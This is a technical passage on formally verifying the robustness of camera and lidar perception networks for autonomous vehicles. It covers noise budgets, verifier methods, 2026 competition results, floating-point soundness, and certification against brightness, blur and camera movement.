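A hypothetical camera shows how much tone mapping matters. Its pixels saturate at 10,000 electrons by day, the read noise is 5 electrons and the raw data have 12 bits. At dusk the camera raises the gain eightfold, so 1,250 electrons give the maximum value. The table shows the standard deviation of the noise in grey levels (0 to 255), before and after a gamma correction of 1/2.2.

| Raw brightness (share of maximum) | Day, before | Day, after | Dusk, before | Dusk, after |
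|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 7.0 |

Bright areas are the noisiest in the raw data, but gamma correction makes dark areas the noisiest, and a pedestrian in dark clothing may well be in one of these at dusk. The last figure is approximate because the noise there is half as large as the signal. *NeRF in the Dark* (2021) explains that noise after tone mapping need not be Gaussian or even average to zero.

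The engineer therefore has to measure the noise at the network's input. One way is to fix the camera in front of a still scene, record several hundred frames through the complete processing chain and compute how much each value varies between frames. The recordings have to cover the range of light levels, gains and temperatures in the operational design domain. EMVA's two-image method for linear cameras does not apply here because it assumes uncorrelated noise, but EMVA has a separate release for cameras that process their images. Another way is to calibrate the raw sensor, simulate its noise in raw images and run those images through the processor. Adding independent noise directly to the processed image is a poor substitute. *A Generative Model for Digital Camera Noise Synthesis* (2023) found independent sampling sufficient for raw images but inadequate for processed ones.

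### From a standard deviation to ε

Suppose the measured noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation σ of 2 grey levels, and the network takes a 128 by 128 colour image. The image has N = 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 values. In a typical frame, the noise would exceed a budget of 2 grey levels at about 15,600 of these values, and exceeding it at just one puts the frame outside the L-infinity ball.

To contain the whole frame with a probability of 99.9%, the engineer can divide the permitted failure probability of 0.001 equally among the values. Each may then exceed ε with a probability of about 2 in 100 million. With Φ⁻¹ as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

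$$\varepsilon = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{0.001}{2N}\right) \approx 2 \times 5.61 = 11.2 \text{ grey levels},$$

or about 11/255. The calculation also holds for correlated noise, because the chance that at least one value exceeds ε is never greater than the sum of the individual chances. It does rely on the Gaussian shape far out in the tails, where real sensors have outlier pixels. The engineer can check this: 1,000 frames contain 49 million values, of which only about one should exceed the limit.

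Two refinements raise the budget. First, at ten frames a second, 99.9% per frame still leaves about one frame outside the set every 100 seconds. Containing all 36,000 frames of an hour's driving with the same probability requires an ε of 7.2 standard deviations, or 14.4 grey levels. Second, the recorded image at the centre of the ball is already noisy. The difference between two noisy frames of the same scene has a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or 2.8 grey levels, which raises the single-frame budget from 11.2 to 15.9. Averaging many frames of a still scene gives a cleaner centre, but nobody can record the same scene twice from a moving car.

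When noise varies with brightness, a single ε for the whole image is also too large for the less noisy pixels. In the table, 5.6 standard deviations is 6.5 grey levels for a bright pixel by day and 39 for a very dark one at dusk. A verifier that accepts a separate interval for each value can use the measured noise at each pixel, which gives a smaller perturbation set with the same coverage.

### Why an L2 certificate can be smaller than the noise

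The Euclidean length of the same noise is close to σ√N, since the squares of all the changes add up. On a scale of 0 to 1,

$$\frac{2}{255}\sqrt{49{,}152} \approx 1.74.$$

If the noise is independent, the length of the noise hardly varies, and almost every noisy frame lies between 1.72 and 1.76 from the clean one. The benchmarks' L2 budget of 36/255 is about 0.14, so the ball contains practically none of these frames. At this image size, the budget corresponds to noise of 0.16 grey levels per value, which is less than the 0.29 that rounding alone produces. The gap is wider for larger images. For a frame from SMIRK's camera, the noise has a length of 8.2, whereas the L-infinity budget rises only from 11.2 to 12.2 grey levels.

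A network with such a small certificate may still tolerate the noise very well, because random changes mostly cancel out. If a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights w, an attacker who may change the image by a length r can move the score by up to r‖w‖ by aligning the change with w. Independent noise moves the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ‖w‖. The noise has a length of σ√N, so an attacker allowed the same length can move the score √N times as far as this standard deviation, or 222 times as far here. For this score, an L2 certificate of radius 3.1σ, about 0.024, is enough to guarantee the decision for 99.9% of noisy frames, even though hardly any of them lie within that radius.

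Deep networks aren't weighted sums, so this explains the effect but doesn't prove it for a detector. Experiments do support it. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) cite Szegedy and colleagues' finding that classifiers withstand Gaussian noise even when it distorts the image more than an adversarial change does. To guarantee this tolerance, a verifier has to work with probabilities. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) uses the mean and covariance of the input noise to estimate the probability that the output stays in a safe region. A covariance matrix can also describe the correlations that demosaicing introduces, which a norm ball ignores.

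### From a lidar datasheet to a perturbation set

A lidar point has a range r and two angles, the azimuth θ and the elevation φ. If the datasheet limits the range error to e_r and the angular errors to e_θ and e_φ, each true point lies in a small cell around the measured one:

$$|r'-r| \le e_r, \qquad |\theta'-\theta| \le e_\theta, \qquad |\varphi'-\varphi| \le e_\varphi.$$

The range error shifts a point along the beam by the same amount at every distance, but the sideways shift from an angular error grows with distance. An error of 0.1 degrees moves a point by 4.7 cm at 27 m and by 8.7 cm at 50 m. Most detectors take x, y and z coordinates, so the engineer has to enclose the possible positions of each point in a box, which also includes some positions outside the datasheet's error limits.

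Missing points need a separate allowance, since no small shift can delete a point. The complete set contains every scan that results from deleting at most k points and moving each of the others within its cell. For a pedestrian with 50 points of whom the sensor may lose two, a program can go through all 1,276 possible combinations of missing points one by one. If the sensor may lose 30, there are about 47 trillion combinations with exactly 30 points missing.

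Datasheet limits need care because published figures for the same sensor can differ. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, found an accuracy of 5 cm in the manual for the Velodyne HDL-64E, but 2 cm in the paper on KITTI, a driving dataset recorded with that sensor. They used the lower figure to build SORBET, a framework that tests how lidar detectors respond to a sensor's normal errors. It shifts points by at most 2 cm, removes one point in 10,000, or removes 60% of the points on each obstacle to imitate a change from white to black paint. They applied 15 versions of these changes to 3,769 KITTI frames and ran five detectors on them, including one from Baidu's Apollo driving system. The table gives the change in the number of detected obstacles. For the shifts, it gives the highest result from three noise distributions applied to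 the whole scan.

| Detector | Shifts up to 2 cm | 1 in 10,000 points removed | 60% of obstacle points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillar | 9.6% | 0% | 20.8% |
| PointRCNN | 17.5% | 0.1% | 23.5% |
| Voxel RCNN (cars only) | 6.4% | 0% | 15.0% |
| TED (cars only) | 3.1% | 0% | 9.8% |
| Apollo | 6.8% | 2.5% | 20.1% |

Removing one point in 10,000 took at most two points from a scan. Pham and colleagues call the resulting loss of detections non-trivial, on thin evidence. Three detectors showed no change. PointRCNN's count changed by 17 obstacles, but it varies by four to seven between runs on identical input. Apollo's 2.5% loss is more worrying and has a plausible cause. Apollo adds up confidence over all the points in a region, so one missing point can push an object below the threshold. However, 12.5% of Apollo's boxes also moved by more than 10 cm, and that share was only slightly higher,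 at 13% to 16%, under every other change except the 60% removal. Part of the effect may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

The results for 2 cm shifts are much stronger. SORBET only samples the set, so it cannot certify a detector, but each lost obstacle is a counterexample to robustness. If PointRCNN loses 17.5% of its detections under random shifts, no verifier can certify more than about 82% of them at that budget, and deliberately chosen shifts might lower that share further.

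Pham and colleagues also fed detection errors into Trajectron++, a network that predicts where other road users will go. Most errors of typical size changed the predicted path by only a few centimetres. But when an obstacle's position in one frame repeated its position in the previous frame, the predicted path moved by 1.8 m on average along one axis. For this predictor, a position that is one frame out of date can change the prediction more than several centimetres of noise.

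### Learned noise models

Some disturbances have no convenient formula, but a small network can learn them from recordings. Waite and colleagues combine a model of ideal measurements with a learned noise model and distinguish between two kinds of noise. Blur and contrast change gradually as the vehicle moves, so a generative network can reproduce them, with one number setting the strength. Reflected lidar rays appear and vanish abruptly, so a classifier predicts which rays a shiny surface will deflect, and the model sets the range of those rays to the maximum. The verifier searches over the vehicle's state and a few noise settings rather than every pixel.

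They first verified a simulated car that climbs a hill using greyscale images of 20 by 30 pixels. They split the proof for blur into 2,057 pieces, which ran in parallel on a 95-core server and took about 17 hours each on average. For a real one-tenth-scale racing car, they used 21 of the lidar's 1,081 rays and trained on 115 recorded drives. They proved that, with an extra network to clean up the scans, the car safely completes a right-hand turn from any starting position in a 20 cm range.

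That proof holds for the learned noise. The classifier used in it predicted all 21 rays correctly in 87% of the training scans, and there were too few drives to hold any back for testing. Simulated crash rates were close to the real ones for some controllers, but for one controller every real drive ended in a crash, while the model predicted that 29% would be safe. A valid proof can be misleading if the modeled noise is milder than the real noise.

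### Images no sensor produces, and images the ball leaves out

The ball of 11.2 grey levels contains many changes that a sensor with independent noise will never produce. At one of its corners, every value has changed by the full 11.2 levels, in whatever pattern is worst for the network. That change has an L2 length of 9.8, more than five times the 1.74 of real noise. So if the verifier returns "not robust", the engineer should check the counterexample's length before attributing the failure to sensor noise. A counterexample with a length far from 1.74 shows a possible attack but is little evidence about noise, and a test with thousands of realistic noise samples is more informative. A length near 1.74 doesn't show that noise would cause the failure either, since an attacker can choose a pattern of that length too.

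The ball leaves out ordinary faults. Defocus can change pixel values by up to 75 grey levels at the edge between a dark jacket (level 50) and a bright road (level 200). Glare can turn the jacket white, a change of 205 levels, and dirt on the lens can hide the pedestrian completely. Raising ε to 205 would not help, because the ball would then also include images in which the pedestrian has vanished, and no detector could be correct on all of them.

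A large change in one place can also matter more than small changes everywhere. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) compared the two on a simulated robot with a depth camera. A budget of 0.3 on a 32 by 32 pixel patch, which imitated a damaged sensor, had more effect than a budget of 0.08 on every pixel and could make the robot exceed its speed limit.

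*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) defines a feasible input space, the set of images that a camera can take from all positions of interest, instead of a ball around each image. This space excludes impossible images and includes large changes with a physical cause, but defining it requires a model of the scene and the camera. For blur, lighting and camera movement, the model can have just one or two physical parameters.

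## Running a verifier and reading its verdict

Once the engineer has fixed the property and the perturbation set, a verifier can try to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. Most leading verifiers compute a range that contains every output the network can produce on the set, then check whether the whole range satisfies the property. Whether the proof succeeds depends on how tight that range is.

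### Bounds on a small example

Many networks are built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them are enough to show how the methods differ:

$$y = 1.5 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

Suppose y is the margin by which "pedestrian" outscores "no pedestrian". The property to prove is then y > 0. The two ReLU terms add up to |x|, so y never falls below 0.5 and the property is true. A verifier has to prove this without trying every x.

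Interval bound propagation carries a lower and an upper limit through the network, one operation at a time. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so y ≥ 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the verdict is "unknown". No input produces −0.5, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. The bound is loose because the method treats the two neurons separately, and in a deep network this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

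Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. If a ReLU's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the straight line through the two end points is an upper bound:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

This gives (x + 1)/2 for one neuron and (1 − x)/2 for the other. When the verifier adds them, x cancels and the sum is 1. So y ≥ 0.5, which proves the property.

This method is also too loose for some networks. The function y = 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) never falls below 0.1 on the same interval, but the best linear bound is −0.15. Branch-and-bound handles such cases by splitting the problem and bounding each part. If the verifier splits the interval at zero, ReLU(x) is linear on each half, and the lower bounds become 0.1 on the left and 0.6 on the right. With the same split in the original example, even plain intervals are enough to prove y ≥ 0.5.

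A verifier can split the problem on an input value or on whether a particular neuron is active, and it continues until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. This makes the method complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic. But 50 undecided neurons can produce up to 2⁵⁰ parts, more than a thousand trillion.

Lipschitz-based certification avoids splitting by computing a constant L that limits how fast the margin can change with the input. It certifies an input if the margin there exceeds Lε. In the original example, the margin at x = 0 is 1.5. The method multiplies the norms of the two layers to get L = 2, although the margin's true rate of change is at most 1. The check therefore succeeds only for ε below 0.75 and fails at ε = 1.

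### Randomized smoothing

All these methods need access to the network's internals. Randomized smoothing needs only its answers. The smoothed predictor g returns the class that the original classifier f chooses most often under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. If f chooses the top class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B < p_A, then g's answer cannot change within an L2 radius of

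$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With the usual choice p_B = 1 − p_A, this becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a real network, so the engineer estimates a lower limit by sampling. If all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p_A is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 3.81σ. If the engineer samples only 1,000 copies and all receive the same label, R is 2.46σ at the same confidence.

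The 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately. Over 1,000 certified images, up to one false certificate would be expected. To have 99.9% confidence in all 1,000 together, the engineer can limit the failure probability to one in a million per image. This reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

The choice of σ matters more. Reaching the benchmarks' L2 budget of 36/255 with 100,000 samples requires a σ of at least 9 grey levels, several times the camera noise of 2 grey levels in the earlier example. The network has to recognise pedestrians in images with this much noise added.

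The certificate also applies to g rather than the original network, which could misclassify the clean image or be easy to attack near it without affecting the proof. Running g in the car takes a lot of computation, because even 100 noisy copies per frame mean 1,000 network evaluations a second at ten frames a second. A vote among 100 copies only estimates g's answer.

| Method | Guarantee | Network size | Cost |
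|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Whole set, but often "unknown" | Large networks, with increasingly loose bounds | About two network evaluations |
| Linear relaxation | Whole set, with tighter bounds | Large networks, limited by memory and loose bounds | Often seconds per image |
| Branch-and-bound | Whole set, complete for ReLU networks given enough time | Hard cases remain even in small networks | Seconds to hours, exponential at worst |
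| Lipschitz bound | Whole L2 ball, useful only if L is small | Large networks, usually with training that keeps L small | Milliseconds per image, once L is known |
| Randomized smoothing | L2 ball around the input, for g, at a stated confidence | Any network that can run often enough | Often 100,000 evaluations per image |

### What the tools could decide in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property with its input set, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns none for an undecided instance, and loses 150 for an incorrect result.

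α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. It combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor (GPU). It had also won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points and PyRAT third with 1,814. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It had no incorrect results in the main track, though an assessor would want more than a clean competition record before relying on its proofs.

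The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on the benchmarks that matter most here. "Undecided" includes time-outs, program errors and "unknown" verdicts.

| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small YOLO detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign detector, two free inputs | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
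| Classifiers trained for certifiability | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. This rate does not indicate how often it would succeed on driving images, because almost a third of the instances come from one text-classification benchmark whose networks have only 30 inputs.

No tool proved robustness for any instance in the traffic-sign benchmark. Its three networks are binarized, meaning most of their weights can only be +1 or −1, so they suit small onboard computers. Two of them classify more than 95% of German test signs correctly. The benchmark tests each network on three images at L-infinity budgets of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, which gives 45 instances, and allows 480 seconds for each. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. No tool decided the other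 nine.

In the detailed results, eight of those nine fall on every fifth entry, which is probably the smallest budget for each image. If so, the tools refuted robustness for all nine images at a budget of 5 or less, but for only one at a budget of 1, which took 316 seconds. It is still unknown whether the other eight are robust at a budget of 1.

The YOLO result, which looks much better, concerns only the reduced model and the one-box property described earlier. The benchmark does show what branching can achieve. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses an attack and linear relaxation but never splits, proved 8 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 66. Over the whole main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. Some of the difference arises because SuperSimple ran without a GPU, but finding a counterexample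 is still usually much easier than proving that none exists.

The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, classify about 60% of small test images correctly, and are tested with a budget of one grey level. The benchmark's creators removed images that an attack could break and images that were easy to verify, so α,β-CROWN's 62% is a poor guide to its performance on ordinary images. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but some of those instances change only one pixel. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of difficulty, and the number of free inputs also matters. Four tools decided every case for the traffic-sign detector with two free inputs.

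### When a verdict deserves trust

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check because most verifiers don't produce a record that a separate program could confirm. Ladner and colleagues list such records as a long-term goal for the competition.

On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 cases and received full marks. However, it came tenth overall and had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. Nobody found a counterexample on the transformer benchmark, so the scoring could not detect a false proof. ACT may be right, but up to 77 of its proofs have no support from any other tool.

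A tool can also score well without proving anything. SobolBox samples the input set and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". It still earned full marks on two benchmarks. NNV, which came fifth, has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An engineer who submits a verdict as evidence should therefore state the tool's name, version and settings.

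SoundnessBench tests verifiers with counterexamples that its creators hid from common attacks. α,β-CROWN handled 59 of the 60 instances correctly and received one penalty, while NeuralSAT received eight. These penalties don't necessarily mean false proofs, because the organisers also penalise invalid counterexamples. Another tool, Agate, had 955 incorrect results, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. An invalid counterexample wastes the engineer's time but is less dangerous than a false proof, which could put an unsafe network on the road.

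### What "unknown" means as evidence

An "unknown" verdict means that the tool found neither a proof nor a counterexample within its limits, so the property may be true or false. Interval bounds returned "unknown" for the small example above, where the property is true. α,β-CROWN would have returned it for one of the traffic signs, where the property is false, if the time limit had been five minutes instead of eight.

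In the certified-training benchmark, α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with 1,000 seconds allowed per image. One network had a clean accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%, with 6.6% of images undecided. A wider version had a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a certified accuracy of 60.3%, with 14.3% undecided. The true share of images on which the network is both correct and robust is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower network, and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. These ranges overlap, so the wider network may be the more robust of the two.

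For a safety argument, the engineer should count undecided images as uncertified and keep them in the total. Leaving them out would raise the wider network's apparent certified accuracy from 60% to 70%. It would also bias the sample, because images are often hard to verify when the network is close to changing its answer. The undecided images are good candidates for more computing time, a smaller perturbation set or physical tests.

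### From exact arithmetic to the onboard computer

Computers store most numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart. If a program adds 0.03 to 1,000,000, the result rounds back to 1,000,000, and adding another 0.03 changes nothing. If it first adds the two small numbers and then the large one, the result is 1,000,000.0625. A compiler that reorders additions can therefore change a network's output even though the formula is the same.

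This has caused difficulties for the competition. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that broke the stated limits by less than a fixed tolerance. That could make a true property appear false, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026 the input must lie exactly inside the set, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of one program. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample also refutes any rival proof. If it only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still receives its points, but rival proofs stand. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed program makes borderline cases reproducible without settling them, since another program might give a different answer. The car's onboard computer will usually run a different program from the organisers', so its answer in these cases might differ too.

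*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* measures how much this can matter. It applies a formally verified certifier, which computes in exact fractions, to three small image classifiers that run in 32-bit arithmetic. A search found false certificates for all three, but only at L2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the classifiers' normal budgets, from 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on the certified test images found none. With 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at radii of up to 0.009.

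Tampering with the weights changed the result. Adding one million to each neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer, and cancelling it in the output layer, left the exact calculation almost unchanged. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, rounding at that scale lost small differences between the scores. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but the attack refuted 24 of those certificates at the normal budget. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for a clothing classifier and 370 for a classifier of small colour photographs. A network from an untrusted supplier could therefore pass both an accuracy test and an exact-arithmetic proof and still be unsafe to deploy.

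The remedy is to bound the rounding error over the whole perturbation ball and require a larger margin. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that the attack had refuted, and it rejected few valid ones, except on the colour photographs. It handles only networks of fully connected layers, so it doesn't yet apply to a typical camera detector. The verifier's own calculations can also introduce rounding errors. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness only when it runs on a CPU, but their 2026 competition entry ran on a machine with a GPU.

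Quantisation changes a network more than rounding does. To save time and energy, engineers often convert a trained network's weights to 8-bit integers. If the weights range from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are then about 0.008 apart, and each weight can move by up to 0.004. The result is a different network, so it is simplest to verify the quantised version directly, if the verifier supports its operations. Otherwise the engineer needs a bound δ on how far any score can differ between the two networks anywhere in the perturbation set. If the correct class provably leads by more than 2δ throughout that set in the original network, it also ranks first throughout the set in the deployed one. Comparing outputs on test images gives only an estimate of δ, not a bound.

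The certificate should identify the exact network file, the compiler and runtime versions, the number format and the processor. If any of them changes, the engineer has to repeat the proof or show that the old margin still covers the difference.

### Verifying only the last layers

The networks that current tools handle well are often much smaller than those in cars. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried to get around this problem for an Audi network that turns a camera image directly into the next point for the car to steer towards. They wanted to prove that when the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far to the left.

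Nobody can write "the road bends right" as a condition on pixels, so they trained a small classifier to recognise it from the neuron values in a layer near the network's output. They then recorded the range of each neuron in that layer over the training images. The verifier left out everything before that layer and checked whether any combination of neuron values within the recorded ranges would make the classifier report a right bend while the network steered far left.

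Ranges alone were often too loose. If two neurons each vary between 0 and 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, separate ranges still allow one to be 0 while the other is 1. So in some cases Cheng and colleagues also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. With these constraints they proved that the network never steers far left on a right bend. They could not prove that it never steers straight ahead on such a bend, and they suspect a flaw in the network.

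The proof assumes that the neuron values stay within the recorded limits while the car drives. The training images came from one section of the German A9 motorway, so the car needs a monitor that warns when a value falls outside those limits. With the monitor in place, the proof applies to any image whose neuron values stay within the limits, which covers far more than a small ball around each image.

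The guarantee also depends on the small classifier, because the proof does not cover a right bend that the classifier misses. Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an image shows a right bend and the classifier misses it, so the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. This figure can make the guarantee look stronger than it is for right bends, because γ is measured over all images. If 10% of images show right bends and the classifier misses 5% of them, γ is only 0.5%, but the guarantee is absent on one right bend in 20.

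An attack could exploit the same weakness by slightly changing an image of a right bend so that the last layers receive the neuron values of an ordinary left bend. The classifier would then report no right bend, the network would steer left, and the monitor would give no warning because all the values are familiar. A local robustness proof for the earlier layers could exclude this for a given image, but the method omits those layers to make verification feasible.

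The method failed earlier for some conditions. The small classifier was barely better than a coin toss at recognising traffic in the neighbouring lanes, probably because the network had discarded that information before its last layers.

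## Certifying physical changes such as light, blur, camera movement and weather

A physically parameterized perturbation uses a few numbers to describe how an image changes when, for example, the sun comes out or the camera tilts. If an engineer writes the altered image as a function of those numbers, the verifier can search over them instead of over every pixel.

Let κ stand for the physical parameters, such as a brightness shift or a camera angle, B for the range to cover, and G_x(κ) for the image that results when the recorded image x undergoes the change. The certificate proves

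$$\forall \kappa \in B:\; f\big(G_x(\kappa)\big) \text{ satisfies } P.$$

The engineer puts G_x in front of the network as extra layers and gives the verifier the combined network, whose only inputs are the parameters κ. The proof covers every image that G_x can produce for κ in B. It applies to driving only if real changes produce those images.

### Brightness and contrast

A uniform change in brightness adds the same number b to every pixel value. A change in contrast stretches or compresses the values around a fixed level μ:

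$$x_i + b,\ \ |b| \le \beta \qquad\qquad \mu + c\,(x_i - \mu),\ \ |c - 1| \le \gamma$$

Both formulas are linear in the unknown number, so one added linear layer represents either exactly. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) uses such layers to verify an Airbus prototype that classifies images from a taxiing aircraft's camera as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. The network has about 8,000 ReLU neurons, takes greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels and classifies 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. The table gives the number of images for which the verifier proved that the class stays correct.

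| Largest change (β or γ) | Brightness, of 1,097 images | Contrast, of 1,145 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,073 (98%) | 1,103 (96%) |
| 0.3 | 1,013 (92%) | 1,009 (88%) |
| 0.5 | 958 (87%) | 839 (73%) |
| 0.7 | not tested | 490 (43%) |
| 0.9 | not tested | 241 (21%) |

On a scale of 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.5 is about 128 grey levels, so these ranges are large. The brightness column leaves out 48 images whose analysis ran out of time. If we count those as uncertified and include the misclassified images, certified accuracy at 0.5 is 71%.

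Elboher and colleagues also saved computing time by inferring about 60% of their results from other results instead of running the verifier. A proof of robustness to a large change covers all smaller changes, and a counterexample to a small change also refutes robustness to larger ones.

The formulas don't model saturation, though. A pixel at 0.9 that brightens by 0.5 reaches 1.4 in the formula, whereas a real pixel stops at 1. The verifier therefore checked some images that no camera can produce and left out the saturated images that a camera does produce. Adding ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) after the linear layer would fix this by limiting each value z to the range from 0 to 1, but it would introduce up to two more undecided neurons per pixel.

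A longer exposure also multiplies the raw signal instead of adding to it. After a gamma correction of 1/2.2, doubling the exposure multiplies every unsaturated value by 2^(1/2.2), or about 1.37. This matches the contrast formula with μ = 0 and c = 1.37. Elboher and colleagues set μ to 0.2585, the mean pixel value, so their contrast range does not exactly contain exposure changes. A single number also can't describe a headlight beam or a shadow that covers half the road, because these change some parts of the image more than others.

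### Blur

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights form a kernel k. Brückner and Lomuscio proposed verification with parameterised kernels in 2025. In its simplest form, the idea is to mix the sharp image with a fully blurred one:

$$x(s) = (1-s)\,x + s\,(k * x), \qquad s \in [0,1].$$

This is linear in s, so one added layer is again enough. But a half-strength mixture differs from a narrower blur. At the earlier edge between a dark jacket (level 50) and a bright road (level 200), an equal mixture of the sharp image and a five-pixel blur raises the two dark pixels nearest the edge to 80 and 65. A three-pixel blur raises the nearest to 100 and leaves the other at 50. A proof over s covers the sharp image, the five-pixel blur and the mixtures of the two, but not the three-pixel blur.

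Modelling a realistic range of blur widths requires a nonlinear function. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) deals with one such function in an airborne wildfire detector from Elbit Systems. A distant new fire is smaller than a pixel, and the optics spread its signal over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The pattern depends on where the fire lies within the central pixel and on the blur width σ, which varies between sensors because of production tolerances. The manufacturer supplies a function that computes the patch, but verifiers cannot handle its operations.

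Refaeli and colleagues therefore trained a network with 18,521 parameters to imitate the function. They placed it in front of the fire classifier, which has 92,481 parameters and takes two successive infrared crops of 25 by 25 pixels. The property is that the classifier's score stays above the alarm threshold for every position within the central pixel, every σ in the production range and every fire intensity in the operating range. The company keeps the ranges for σ and intensity confidential, so an outside assessor cannot judge whether they are realistic.

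With a limit of four hours per background image, α,β-CROWN proved the property for 548 backgrounds, found counterexamples for 212 and ran out of time on 1,251. These results add up to 2,011 backgrounds, although the description of the set-up mentions 1,698. On average, a proof took 2.2 hours and a counterexample took 44 seconds.

A second property had only one free parameter, the strength of the fire's signal. It required that the classifier's score not fall below its starting value as the signal grew to as much as twice its original strength. The verifier decided all 2,011 cases in under five minutes each, proving the property in 1,134 and finding counterexamples in 877. In a counterexample, the score fell below its starting value, which is odd but does not necessarily mean that the classifier missed the fire.

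The blur proofs hold only for the imitation network. Refaeli and colleagues argue that its error is negligible because it stayed below the sensor's noise floor on held-out samples. They have not proved this for every setting, but they plan to verify the imitation too. If someone proved that no pixel in the patch is wrong by more than η, a certificate that let each of the 25 pixels vary freely by up to η would also hold for the manufacturer's own function. Letting the pixels vary would add 25 inputs to a problem on which the verifier already times out in 62% of cases.

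### Camera rotation and movement

When the camera moves, each pixel shows a different point of the scene. As the camera turns past a traffic sign, one pixel may go from black to white to grey, so no single linear layer can represent the change.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, solve this for flat objects such as road signs and lane markings. Two photographs of a flat surface are related by a homography, a mapping that turns straight lines into straight lines. If the camera rotates by R and shifts by t, the mapping is

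$$H = K\left(R - \tfrac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\right)K^{-1},$$

where K contains the focal length and image centre, n is the direction the surface faces and d is its distance from the camera. For each pixel p of the new image, H⁻¹p gives the point in the recorded image that p now shows. The new pixel value is an interpolation between the recorded values around that point.

This makes each pixel value a known curve over the camera angle or shift. The method samples the curve and fits two straight segments close below it and two close above. It then uses the curve's steepest possible slope to calculate how far the curve could cross the segments between samples. Shifting the segments outwards by that amount gives bounds that are certain to hold, which a verifier then uses.

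Durand and colleagues tested traffic-sign networks from the verification competition on 100 images under six movements, with rotations of up to 5 degrees and shifts of up to 1 metre. They could not certify any image for any movement, although 178 checks timed out. They note that these networks are also brittle under ordinary pixel noise. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the share of images certified under sideways rotation (yaw) fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and 0% at 10 degrees. The angles are nominal because the researchers had to estimate a focal length for each dataset.

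Their case study is closer to practice and uses a classifier that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible. The classifier was trained without any attempt to make it robust. They certified 16% of the test images for shifts of up to 10 cm and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree.

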